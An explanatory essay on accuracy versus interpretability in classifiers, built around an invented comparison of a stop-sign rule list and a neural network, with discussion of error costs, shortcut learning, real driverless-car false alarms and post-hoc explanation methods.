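# Accuracy versus interpretability in classifiers: telling stop signs from jackets

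## The question and the two classifiers

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, as does a program that marks whether a medical scan shows a tumour. Most classifiers now learn their task from examples, and many of the most accurate are neural networks, whose workings not even their builders can follow in useful detail. Others apply a few short rules, which are easier to check and dispute, but they sometimes make more mistakes. Statisticians were discussing this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by 1999, as Fazelpour notes in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a philosophical study of such trade-offs. It has since become a policy matter, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks researchers for guidance on such trade-offs in its framework for managing AI risk.

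In a constructed example, two programs sort pictures into stop signs and jackets. One is a neural network that gets 990 of 1,000 test pictures right. The other is a short list of rules that anyone can read, and it gets 950 right. Which program should a person prefer, and how does the answer depend on the value of being able to read the rules in a particular use?

### How a classifier learns, and how people test it

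Write the classifier as a function h that takes a picture x and returns a label, 1 for "stop sign" or 0 for "jacket". To find a good h, a programmer collects pictures that people have already labelled and hands them to a learning algorithm. The algorithm searches a family of possible functions, H, for the one that does best on those examples:

h* = argmin L(h), over all h in H

Here L, the loss, measures how badly h does on the labelled pictures. The simplest loss counts the mistakes. The search is called training, and the pictures it uses are the training set. Researchers call the whole procedure supervised learning because every example is labelled with the right answer.

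The formula contains no description of signs or clothes, so the algorithm keeps whatever happens to separate the two sets of pictures. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton imagines a collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might learn to label every orange object a basketball.

A high score on the training pictures proves little, since a program could get it by memorising them. The programmer therefore holds back some of the labelled pictures, called the test set, and measures accuracy as the share of these that the finished classifier gets right. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, sums up the practice as "Anything goes on the training set". Builders may train a classifier however they like, and its score on the test set determines its rank.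 The method has become so dominant that, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new machine learning technique rests largely on whether it beats the previous best score.

The Max Planck essay reports that the ranking of image classifiers tends to stay the same when the test data changes, while their accuracy figures shift, even between similar collections. If that holds for the two programs here, it is safer to conclude from a test that the network beats the rules than that it beats them by four points. But the finding comes from comparisons among popular image models of the 2010s, and it may not apply to a comparison between a network and a handful of rules.

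### A list of rules and a network

A rule list is a series of tests that a program applies in order until one settles the answer. Writing one for stop signs is easier because the signs have features people can name. The Federal Highway Administration's *STOP and YIELD Signs and Plaques* (2009) describes the U.S. sign as an octagon with a white border and the word STOP in white on red. The sign is also as wide as it is tall. The agency's manual on traffic signs, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), sets a minimum size of 30 by 30 inches on ordinary single-lane roads and 36 by 36 inches on multi-lane roads.

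The interpretable classifier of the example, the rule model, uses only the colour and the proportions:

1. Find the largest red region in the picture. If there is no red region, answer "jacket".
2. If the region is about as wide as it is tall, answer "stop sign".
3. Otherwise, answer "jacket".

A training algorithm can still use the labelled pictures to set which shades count as red and how much the width and height may differ. Once those numbers are fixed, a person with a ruler and a printout can work out the program's answer for any picture. They can also guess where the rules will fail before anyone runs a test. A red jacket spread out with its sleeves to the sides may be about as wide as it is tall, and the rule model will classify it as a stop sign. A sign photographed from a sharp angle looks narrower than it is, so the rule model may classify it as a jacket.

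A neural network has layers of simple units instead of such a list. The units in the lowest layer take in the picture's pixels. Each unit in the next layer combines the numbers it receives from below, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes the result up. The top layer produces the label. During training, according to Scientific American, the algorithm gradually adjusts the strength of each connection until the labels are correct.

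Every one of those connection strengths can be read, but reading them hardly helps. AlexNet, a well-known network that labels photographs, has over 60 million of them. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist who builds tools for looking inside networks, told the magazine Nautilus that to claim some understanding of AlexNet "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". None of the numbers is labeled with a feature such as "red" or "eight corners".

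The network is opaque in the sense that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation between them. The rule model is interpretable because a suitably trained person can follow every step. The distinction is less clear than these two examples suggest, since no reader could follow a list of ten thousand rules. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as dependent on the task and the audience as well as the program.

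One reason to use an opaque classifier is that it can be more accurate, as a small experiment in *Interpretability in ML*, a blog overview of the field, suggests. Its author trained a decision tree, which is a branching set of yes-or-no tests, to recognise handwritten digits from five measurements that a person can understand: the brightness of the image, the brightness of its outline, the number of corners, the width and the height. A tree three levels deep labelled 33% of the training pictures correctly, and one ten levels deep labelled only about 50% correctly. The author then trained a three-level tree on the raw pixel values instead, and it reached 50% on both the training and the test pictures. Its tests depend on the greyness of particular pixels, and the author could not say why those pixels mattered.

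Neither tree classifies digits well, and five hasty measurements are a poor test of what readable features can do. Still, the experiment shows that the difficulty with pictures lies in getting readable inputs. A three-level tree is easy to follow on paper whichever inputs it gets, but pictures arrive as pixels, and somebody has to turn those pixels into features like "corner" or "width" before a rule can use them. The rules cannot use anything that person leaves out. A network doesn't have this restriction because it builds its own intermediate measurements during training, though people have no words for most of them.

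### The results on 1,000 pictures

Suppose the test set consists of 500 pictures of stop signs and 500 of jackets. A missed sign is a stop sign that the classifier labels a jacket, and a false alarm is a jacket that it labels a stop sign. The figures in the table are invented for this example.

| | Missed signs (of 500 signs) | False alarms (of 500 jackets) | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
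| Rule model | 2 | 48 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Network | 8 | 2 | 10 | 99.0% |

The rule model makes five times as many errors as the network, but the network misses four times as many stop signs. Nearly all of the rule model's errors are false alarms, and most of those are red jackets, as a reader of the rules would expect. No one can find a similar pattern in the network's ten errors by looking at its weights.

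### Why stop signs and jackets

Anyone can tell whether a picture shows a stop sign or a jacket, so the only hard part of the example is choosing between the two programs. Real disputes about opaque classifiers tend to concern loans, diagnoses or prison sentences, where it takes an expert to judge whether an answer was wrong, and experts disagree.

People can also name the features that distinguish the two classes. A stop sign is an octagon with a word on it, and a jacket has sleeves and a zip. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a program relies on the right features or on something correlated with them. For many other tasks, that question has no clear answer. AlexNet can tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian, but most people who can do the same would struggle to write down how. The stop sign example therefore favours rules, especially since engineers designed stop signs to be recognisable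 by colour and shape. A three-line program may not get anywhere near 95% on dog breeds.

Stop signs and jackets are also a useful pair because the harm from a mistake clearly depends on where the classifier is used. If either program sorts photographs for a clothing shop, a false alarm leaves a red jacket out of the catalogue until someone notices, and a missed sign puts a stop sign among the coats. In a car, the same errors have different consequences. The federal manual requires a stop sign wherever a full stop is always necessary on the approach to an intersection, so a car that mistakes the sign for a jacket may drive straight into crossing traffic.

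False alarms also happen on real roads, where a car that stops for no reason endangers whoever is behind it. Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, got Waymo's driverless cars to stop for him by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists the episode as a hazard and records no harm. Carr guessed, according to Carscoops, that the cars might be confusing him with a construction worker holding up a sign. Futurism reports that a Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, found his car kept braking hard on the same stretch of road and eventually traced the fault to a giant stop sign on a billboard.

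These cars run far larger systems than a two-class sorter. The cases also differ from the example because a stop sign printed on a shirt could reasonably be labelled "stop sign", while a plain red jacket could not. The cars arguably recognised the picture correctly but wrongly treated it as a real road sign. The cases are still relevant here because an error that does no harm in a shop can make a car brake in traffic.

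### Three questions

Arguments about accuracy and interpretability often run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Whether interpretability must reduce accuracy is a question about every classifier that someone could build for a task. Fazelpour treats the demand for interpretability as a constraint that shrinks the set of available classifiers. The constraint cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy, because it only removes classifiers, but it may leave that accuracy unchanged if some interpretable classifier is among the most accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) even calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability.

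The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable classifier has to be measured for each task. The two programs in the example differ by 40 pictures in 1,000, or four percentage points. Adding a rule that counts corners might eliminate most of the errors on red jackets and close much of that gap, while keeping the list short enough to read. The loss due to interpretability itself is the difference in accuracy between the best available classifier and the best available interpretable one, which nobody knows until people have made a serious effort to write good rules.

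Whether interpretability is worth a loss of accuracy depends on what the errors do and on what people gain from being able to follow the program, so no test set can settle it. Nautilus describes a large insurance company that faced this choice. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, had built the company a neural network that he could not explain to them. He also offered a less accurate, rule-based model. The company was mathematically sophisticated and cared about every percentage point, but it chose the rules because, Malioutov said, "they could relate to [it] more". This is evidence that one firm would give up some accuracy for a model it could follow. The story does not report how the two models would have performed afterwards, so it is unclear whether the firm chose well.

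Nov and Stoyanovich describe two camps. One holds that more explainable models are less accurate, and uses opaque models whenever accuracy is important. The other holds that this trade-off rarely appears in practice, and concludes that people should always prefer the simpler model. Both camps base their advice about which model to use on how often the trade-off occurs, which isn't enough to justify it. Even if the trade-off is rare, it may be present in a particular case, as it is between the network and the rule model. When it is present, an interpretable model may still be worth the loss of accuracy.

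Fazelpour takes the last point further, arguing that people seldom want interpretability for its own sake. They want it because it may help them catch errors, contest a decision or know when to overrule the machine. A classifier is usually one part of a longer process that involves people, and the quality of the final decisions is what matters. On this view, a somewhat less accurate but more interpretable classifier could make the decisions of the whole process more accurate.

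## What an accuracy figure leaves out

In both the network's 99.0% accuracy and the rule model's 95.0%, a missed sign and a false alarm each count as one error. In a car, a missed sign usually does much more harm, so the program with more errors can be safer if it misses fewer signs.

### When one error costs more than the other

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed sign cost c. On the 1,000 test pictures, the rule model's two missed signs and 48 false alarms cost 2c + 48. The network's eight missed signs and two false alarms cost 8c + 2. The rule model is cheaper when

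2c + 48 < 8c + 2, that is, when c > 46/6, or about 7.7.

If a missed sign counts as three false alarms, the network's errors total 26 and the rule model's total 54. If it counts as twenty, the totals are 162 and 88, so even someone who saw no value in being able to read the rules would choose the rule model.

That result depends on only ten missed signs. If the two programs really missed signs equally often, chance would split ten misses at least as unevenly as eight to two about one time in nine. Anyone putting either program in a car should first test it on far more than 500 signs.

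A programmer can also make the network miss fewer stop signs without retraining it. The network usually produces a score between 0 and 1 for "stop sign", and the program gives that answer when the score is above a threshold the programmer chooses. If the network's figures came from a threshold of 0.5, lowering it would correct some missed signs but turn some correctly labelled jackets into false alarms. Suppose the score p is an accurate probability and missing a sign is c times as bad as a false alarm. Answering "jacket" then has an expected loss of pc, and answering "stop sign" has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the program should answer "stop sign" whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + c). For c = 20, the threshold drops from 0.5 to just under 0.05.

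How much lowering the threshold helps depends on the scores the network gave the signs it missed. If those scores were around 0.3, a lower threshold might leave the network with two missed signs and 12 false alarms. Its cost would then be 2c + 12, which is 36 less than the rule model's for any c. But if the network was almost certain that those signs were jackets, the threshold has to fall much further to catch them, and many real jackets will score above it too. With two missed signs and 60 false alarms, the network's cost would again be higher than the rule model's. The accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases because it describes the network at a single threshold. Networks also tend to be overconfident, so a programmer should try several thresholds on labelled pictures kept apart from the test set rather than trust the formula alone.

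The rule model can also be adjusted. Allowing a larger difference between a region's width and height would catch more signs photographed from an angle, but would also mistake more jackets for signs. A fair comparison uses the best settings of each program for the given value of c. Treating one kind of error as worse than the other therefore doesn't in itself favour readable rules, but it does mean that a lead of four percentage points in accuracy may be a large advantage, no advantage, or a disadvantage.

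### When stop signs are rare

Half of the test pictures show stop signs, but few real collections would have that balance. The next table gives the expected results on 10,000 pictures with different shares of signs, assuming each program keeps its error rates from the test. The rule model misses 0.4% of signs and mistakes 9.6% of jackets for signs, while the network misses 1.6% of signs and mistakes 0.4% of jackets for signs. All of the table's figures are calculated from the invented test results.

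| Share of stop signs | Rule model: missed signs, false alarms | Network: missed signs, false alarms | Accuracy of rule model | Accuracy of network | Rule model is cheaper if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4, 950.4 | 1.6, 39.6 | 90.5% | 99.6% | 759 |
| 50% | 20, 480 | 80, 20 | 95.0% | 99.0% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 36, 96 | 144, 4 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.85 |

The break-even value of c is 7.7 multiplied by the number of jackets per stop sign. The rule model misses fewer signs than the network but mistakes more jackets for signs, so its advantage shrinks when signs are rare. If signs make up 1% of cases, about nine in ten of its "stop sign" answers are wrong, compared with fewer than three in ten of the network's. A missed sign would then have to be as bad as 759 false alarms before the rules became the better choice. That ratio might be reasonable if a missed sign caused a fatal crash,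 but the frequent false alarms would probably lead the people in the car to switch the program off before it could prevent one.

When 90% of the pictures are signs, the rule model is more accurate. The order reverses once signs make up more than about 88% of the pictures, even though the programs themselves stay the same. Which program is more accurate therefore depends on the mix of pictures.

When one class is rare, a program can also score well without telling the classes apart. A program that always answers "jacket" is right on 99% of the pictures in the first row, well ahead of the rule model, but it never finds a sign. Khurshudov (2015) gives a similar example in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears*, a blog post on image recognition. With 99 leopards and one sofa, always answering "leopard" gives an error rate of 1%.

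### Right answers from the wrong features

A classifier may also be right on the test data for a reason that stops holding once people use it. Suppose a photographer took most of the stop-sign pictures outdoors and most of the jacket pictures against a studio wall. A network could then label nearly all of them correctly by checking for sky. Sky would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data but doesn't make the label correct.

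A test set guards against memorising but not against a classifier relying on the sky behind the stop signs, because the test pictures come from the same collection and have the same sky in them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier with high test accuracy that turned out to rely on rulers, which appeared in the photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. Medical records misled a well-known model of pneumonia risk in the same way.

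Their own experiment, presented in 2021, measured how little of a picture a network needs. They took networks trained on whole pictures and masked each picture one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. They replaced each masked pixel with the average value across all pictures, and stopped at the smallest set of pixels that kept the confidence above a fixed level. For larger pictures they used a faster version that masks pixels in batches. In both versions the remaining pixels keep their original colours, so the method adds nothing to the picture that might fool the network.

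On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, classifiers could reach 99% confidence from less than 5% of the pixels on average. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network called Inception v3 reached 90% confidence from about 9% of the pixels. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were on the plate and the table behind it, and in a picture of a street sign, they were in the sky.

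The researchers then kept only the top 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 test picture. The network ResNet18 labelled 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2% of the whole pictures. When they kept a random 5% instead, it got about 10% right, about the same as guessing. Four people classified a sample of the selected remnants and averaged 19.2% correct, although people get roughly 94% of the whole pictures right.

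Carter and colleagues conclude that these collections of pixels contain real statistical patterns that people can't see. As evidence, they trained new ResNet18 networks on only the selected pixels, and these reached about 95% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. However, the original network had chosen the pixels, and its selection may have revealed the answer. If it tended to keep pixels along the lower edge for ships, for example, a new network could learn that pattern instead of anything in the photograph. Other networks trained on whole pictures also did poorly on the selected pixels. A second ResNet18, which differed from the first only in its random starting point, classified 25.8% of the first one's reduced pictures correctly. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can classify a picture with high confidence when almost nothing recognisable is visible, but weaker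 evidence that it ignores the object when the whole picture is there.

Damaging one part of a picture and leaving the rest alone tests more directly what a network relies on. Singla and Feizi (2022) did this in two stages in *Salient ImageNet*. They first selected, for each of 232 ImageNet classes, the five units in a network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to predicting that class. Five crowd workers per unit saw the pictures that activated it most strongly, with the responsible region highlighted, and judged whether that region belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 of the 1,160 units, most of the workers chose a separate object or the background. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one such unit, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five were of this kind.

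Next, they added visual noise to the highlighted regions, weak enough to leave the content recognisable, and tested an ordinary network called ResNet-50 on the results. Without the noise, it had correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes, or male ducks. Noise on the bird lowered that by at most 4.6 percentage points, but noise on surroundings such as the water lowered it by at least 41.5. Noise on the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters had a similar effect. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some feature outside the object lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. Averaged over all the classes, noise on the surroundings lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the object in all four networks they tested.

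The test score is a poor guide to how much the networks rely on an object's surroundings. They labelled every picture of an ostrich or a triumphal arch correctly, but very heavy noise on the surroundings cut accuracy to about 40% for the arches and almost to zero for the ostriches.

The figures don't give the rate of shortcuts in ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which networks did especially well or badly. The highlighted regions are also approximate, so some of the noise meant for the water may have landed on the duck. Using the surroundings is not always a fault, since people also find it easier to recognise a duck on a pond, and it does no harm as long as the ducks appear on water.

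The rule model also uses a shortcut. It checks whether an object is red and about as wide as it is tall, but a square red cushion would pass both tests. Someone still has to notice this problem, but they can do so by reading the second rule, whereas finding the network's reliance on water took a purpose-built method and more than a thousand questions to crowd workers.

### Shortcuts in newer studies

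Later work has found shortcuts that nobody could spot by looking at the pictures. A digital photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and of how the file was compressed. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then trained networks on versions of the collection in which a growing share of pictures had their class's setting. As that share grew, accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same scheme but fell on the original test pictures, slightly at first and then sharply. Someone who had only the compressed test set would have concluded that the networks were getting better.

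The researchers made those links far stronger than those they found in ordinary collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression and class is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, while their artificial links went up to about 1. Networks trained on the larger version were still more sensitive to compression, though small differences in training may explain part of that. Similar associations exist for cameras, as in a large set of captioned web pictures where photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than those of plots of land.

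A shortcut can also be hard to locate inside the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair a picture with a copy that lacks one cue, such as the background behind a bird, and run both through the same classifier. At each layer, they replace the original picture's numbers at the cue's location with those from the copy. They report that the swap largely undoes the cue's effect on the answer in early layers but does little in later ones, where the influence has spread to other locations. An engineer who examined only the background region of a late layer might therefore wrongly conclude that the background hadn't mattered.

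Newer models can also rate an image as a strong match for a class when people see almost nothing in it. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts with a white canvas and adjusts it until a model rates it as close to a chosen class. The method works on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and on DINOv3, another widely used vision model, but pictures made for one rarely work on the other. Because the algorithm searches for such pictures, the results don't show what the models use in ordinary photographs.

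Researchers can also be too quick to blame a shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 versions of CLIP, criticises an earlier benchmark that sorts animal pictures into easy and hard sets according to CLIP's accuracy. A low score on the hard set may suggest that a model depends on familiar backgrounds when it is actually confusing similar species. Nor does a high score prove that the model relies on the animal. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the background while keeping the animal the same.

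### When the pictures change

A shortcut causes errors when a classifier is given pictures in which the shortcut no longer holds. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. Distribution shift can lower accuracy even when nobody has identified a shortcut. In the overinterpretation study, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures to 75.1% on a version with blur, noise and other distortions.

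Carter and colleagues also trained a version of ResNet18 with a random fifth of the pixels blacked out in every picture, and did the same during testing. This version scored slightly lower on the ordinary pictures, at 94.2%, but reached 80.4% on the distorted ones. A buyer who compared only the scores on ordinary pictures would have chosen the network that did worse on distorted ones. Both versions are opaque, so interpretability doesn't explain the difference.

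Distortions like blur are easy to anticipate, but few people would have thought to test a driverless car on a man in a stop-sign T-shirt, as Jason Carr did with Waymo's cars. In his first video, he came out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt, and the car stopped. Commenters objected that it might have stopped for a pedestrian stepping into the road. Carr then repeated the test four times from the pavement. Jordan Mulach of CarExpert reports that the cars stopped in three of these tests, and that a stopped car drove on once Carr walked away or hid the shirt. Carscoops adds that the cars responded less consistently at night, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

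The videos make it likely that the print contributed to the stops, since hiding it was enough to get a car moving again, but they don't show how the software interpreted the shirt. It may have classified the shirt as an ordinary roadside sign. Or, as Carr guessed, it may have treated him like a road worker, which would be a sensible precaution. Waymo had not responded to Carscoops' request for comment. The OECD entry on the episode attributes the stops to a misreading of the shirt as a real traffic signal, but that text is labeled AI-generated, so it adds no evidence about the cause. Without the car's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether the stops were a fault or a precaution, and the two would call for different responses from the engineers.

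Stopping for a shirt is a false alarm, and the opposite error can be more dangerous. Vezess' *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (2024), a Hungarian article on the videos, raises the possibility of someone wearing a shirt with a 90 km/h speed limit on it near a school where the limit is 30. Nobody seems to have tried that, but researchers at UC Irvine (2025) showed that coloured stickers on road signs could make self-driving vehicles' sign recognition miss real signs or detect ones that weren't there. According to Futurism's *Police Officer Helplessly Waves Arms at Waymo That Careened Wrong Way*, a school district in Austin, Texas, accused Waymo's cars in late 2025 of passing school buses with flashing red lights. A federal recall followed, and the article reports that the problem persisted months later. It doesn't give the cause, so there is no reason to assume that the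 two kinds of error are related.

A similar and better-understood case in object recognition involves a leopard-print sofa. In 2015 Khurshudov gave a photograph of the sofa to CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and the network labelled it as one of the big spotted cats. He also tried several commercial services, and none recognized the sofa once he turned the picture on its side.

His explanation, which he presents as a guess, starts from how such networks process a picture. They apply small filters across the whole image, each responding to a local pattern such as a cluster of spots. Leopards, jaguars and cheetahs take many postures, which makes their outlines hard to learn, but their spots are visible in nearly every photograph and differ between species. A network can therefore do well by detecting spots and ignoring body shape. Spotted sofas are so rare in the training pictures that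 ignoring shape barely lowers its accuracy. A single example can't prove the explanation, but later experiments that Carter and colleagues cite give it some support. In those, networks could still classify pictures scrambled into texture that people could not.

The shirt and the sofa both carry a pattern that normally identifies something else. Adding spotted sofas to the training pictures would probably fix that one mistake, but Khurshudov argues that there will always be another object with an unexpected pattern. A test set has the same limitation, since it contains only the unusual cases that someone thought to include.

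Readable rules can fail just as badly on unfamiliar pictures. If years of sun faded a stop sign to pale pink, the rule model would find no red region and answer "jacket". The network might do better, because it may have learned to use the white letters or the eight corners as well as the colour. In a town full of faded signs, the rule model could therefore lose its advantage and miss more signs than the network. Someone who read the first rule could foresee this and loosen the definition of red or repaint the signs. To learn how the network handles faded signs, they would have to collect pictures of them and test it.

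## What makes a classifier interpretable

If we call a model interpretable when a suitably trained person can follow its computation, we still have to say how long that may take and whether the person must understand what each step means or only carry it out. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop paper, Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying which of several properties they meant. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, discusses two kinds of opacity and asks which of five common properties of deep networks are enough to produce each.

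People also confuse interpretability with disclosure. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be a black box because nobody could understand it or because its owner keeps it secret. If a company sold the rule model as a sealed program, customers could not read the rules unless the company published them, which would take three lines of text. Publishing the network's weights would not help anyone follow how it classifies objects.

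Trust is also separate from interpretability. Lipton observes that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it even if it isn't interpretable. An interpretable model can still be wrong. For example, a reader can see exactly why the rule model mistakes a square red cushion for a stop sign.

### Running a model by hand

Lipton's strictest test, which he calls simulatability, is whether a person could take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The rule model passes because each picture takes about a minute. A network the size of AlexNet fails because, at one second for each of its 60 million numbers, a single picture would take nearly two years, and longer in practice because the network uses many of those numbers repeatedly. People may disagree about how long is reasonable, but Lipton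 argues that human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

The test depends on size, though, and a list of rules can be long. Suppose a programmer tries to improve the rule model by adding exceptions for signs behind branches, signs at dusk and red jackets on hangers, until the list has 5,000 rules. Each rule is still in plain English, but at five seconds a rule, a person would need about seven hours to classify a picture that only the last rule settles. Reading the list in advance doesn't help much, because rule 4,000 applies only to pictures that the previous 3,999 left undecided, and nobody can say what it does without knowing which pictures those are.

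A tiny neural network might take five measurements as inputs and pass them through three units to a single output. It has 22 weights and biases, so a person with a calculator could work out its output in a few minutes. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact network.

The arrangement of the rules also matters. If the programmer could organise the same 5,000 tests as a balanced tree, each picture would pass through only 12 or 13 of them. A person could then trace any single decision in about a minute but could not keep the whole tree in mind. That would be enough for a driver who wants to know why the car braked yesterday, but not for an engineer who wants to predict what the program will do with faded signs. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle seven things at once,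 give or take two, and for data in tables she treats a small number of variables as a useful measure of interpretability.

### Whether the parts mean anything

A model may also be interpretable because each input, number and calculation in it has an intuitive explanation, a property Lipton calls decomposability. The list of 5,000 rules has this property even though nobody could run it by hand. The blogger's three-level tree on raw pixels lacks it, since anyone could run the tree in seconds without knowing why a particular pixel mattered.

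The rule model also passes this test, at least if "red" means what it appears to mean. The network mostly fails it. Singla and Feizi needed crowd workers to interpret just some of ResNet-50's units, all near the end of the computation.

Even in a simple model, the meaning of a weight can be less clear than it looks. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on "vaccinated" in a model of flu risk seems to show whether vaccination goes with more flu or less. Lipton points out that this weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight has the same label in either case, so a reader who saw only one version of the model could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

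Lipton's remaining form of transparency concerns training. Training a linear model provably arrives at a single best solution. The rule model has so few adjustable numbers that a program could try every combination on a fine grid and keep the best. Nobody can give such a guarantee for modern networks. For example, the two copies of ResNet18 with different random starting points came to rely on different pixels. This form of transparency matters most to someone who plans to retrain a classifier automatically on new pictures, and little to a driver who will only use the finished program.

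### What "red" refers to

The rules refer to red regions, but the program receives pixels. Each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. To find red regions, the program could count a pixel as red if its red value is above 120 and at least twice as large as each of the others, then join neighbouring red pixels. (These thresholds are invented, like the rest of the example.) A reader can follow this procedure and see where it differs from the ordinary meaning of "red". At dusk, for example, the red value may fall below 120 on a sign that any passer-by would call red.

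"Eight-sided" is much harder to compute. The program has to find edges, fit straight lines to them, decide which lines belong to the same outline and count the corners, and a shadow or a branch across the sign can cause errors at every step. A programmer might instead train a small network to detect octagons and use its output in the rule "If the region is red and octagonal, classify it as a stop sign." The rule would be as easy to read as before, but explaining why the program found an octagon in the collar of a jacket would require studying the network, so the opacity would have moved from the final step to an earlier one. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then derive the class from those alone, have the same structure.

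Lipton describes a related problem with linear models. They often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and the processing can obscure what the inputs mean. The network does its own processing, so it can take simple inputs, though its computation is complex.

Moving the opacity into the feature detectors still has some value. If the program reports an octagon where there is none, a user can see which part failed. An engineer can test the octagon detector on its own with hexagons and round signs. But neither can be sure what the detector learned. If every octagon in its training pictures was a stop sign photographed outdoors, it may have learned to detect a red object against the sky, and the word "octagonal" in the rule would then be misleading.

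John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), turns this worry into a general argument. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use the words "season" and "sprinkler", and a programmer could replace them with random strings without changing any result. The same equations could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

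Wentworth holds that interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and that labeling a part isn't enough to connect it. If a diagram has a node called "tree", someone still has to check that it corresponds to trees, just as they would for a unit in a neural network. He sees an advantage in networks because their units have no names, so nobody is tempted to think they understand a unit before checking it.

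One commenter on the post agrees with its point but finds the title too strong. If a structured model solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers and a network needs 5,000, the structured model is obviously easier to interpret, because there are only five meanings to work out. The advantage disappears if the two models have a trillion and a quadrillion numbers. Another commenter doubts that structured models can generally stay small, but thinks they can when people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, or when the data are too noisy to support anything more complicated. Stop signs meet the first condition unusually well.

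Labels also differ in where they come from. A person wrote the definition of "red" in the rule model, and anyone can read the inequalities and predict that they will be unreliable at dusk. The definition may still not match what people call red, so it needs testing on pictures, but the reader knows what to test. The label on the learned octagon detector reflects only what the programmer hoped the network would learn. Wentworth's argument is therefore much stronger against readable rules built on learned concepts than against rules whose concepts have readable definitions in terms of pixels. Image classifiers that use concepts more complicated than "red" will usually rely on learned ones.

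### Explaining the network after training

Humans fail all of Lipton's tests of transparency. Nobody can work through another person's brain step by step, and people may use different processes to make decisions than to explain them. They can still explain a decision afterward. Post-hoc explanation does the same for an opaque model, using a separate method after training. This is attractive because it leaves the network unchanged, with its 99.0% accuracy intact.

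Lipton warns that such accounts can be plausible but false, as people's accounts of their own decisions can be. He cites reports that attributing university admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An engineer who adjusts an explanation method until users find its output satisfying may unintentionally produce explanations that are also plausible but false.

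Some methods use examples to explain a classifier's decisions. If the network missed a stop sign, a program could retrieve the training pictures that produced the most similar activity in the network's upper layers. If they were all pictures of red anoraks, the engineer would have a clue about why the network missed the sign.

A more common method for pictures is the heat map, or saliency map. In the basic version, a program calculates how much the network's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. A map for a stop sign might highlight the outline and the letters. This suggests that the network responded to the sign and not to the sky, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on the shape, the word or the contrast in colour.

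The map also describes only that picture. According to Lipton, moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. In an example from Rudin, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute. Maps tend to highlight edges, whichever class the engineer asks about. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct class, because it makes the explanation look more informative than it is. An engineer studying a missed sign should ask for the maps for both "stop sign" and "jacket", but will learn little from them if they match.

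An engineer can also build a simple stand-in for the network by showing the network thousands of pictures, recording its answers and training a small decision tree to reproduce them. A local stand-in approximates the network only for variations of one picture. To build one, the engineer greys out different patches of a photograph, notes how the network's score changes, and fits a linear model that gives each patch a weight. This model may describe the network well for that photograph but be useless for the next one.

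### How far a stand-in can be trusted

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time.

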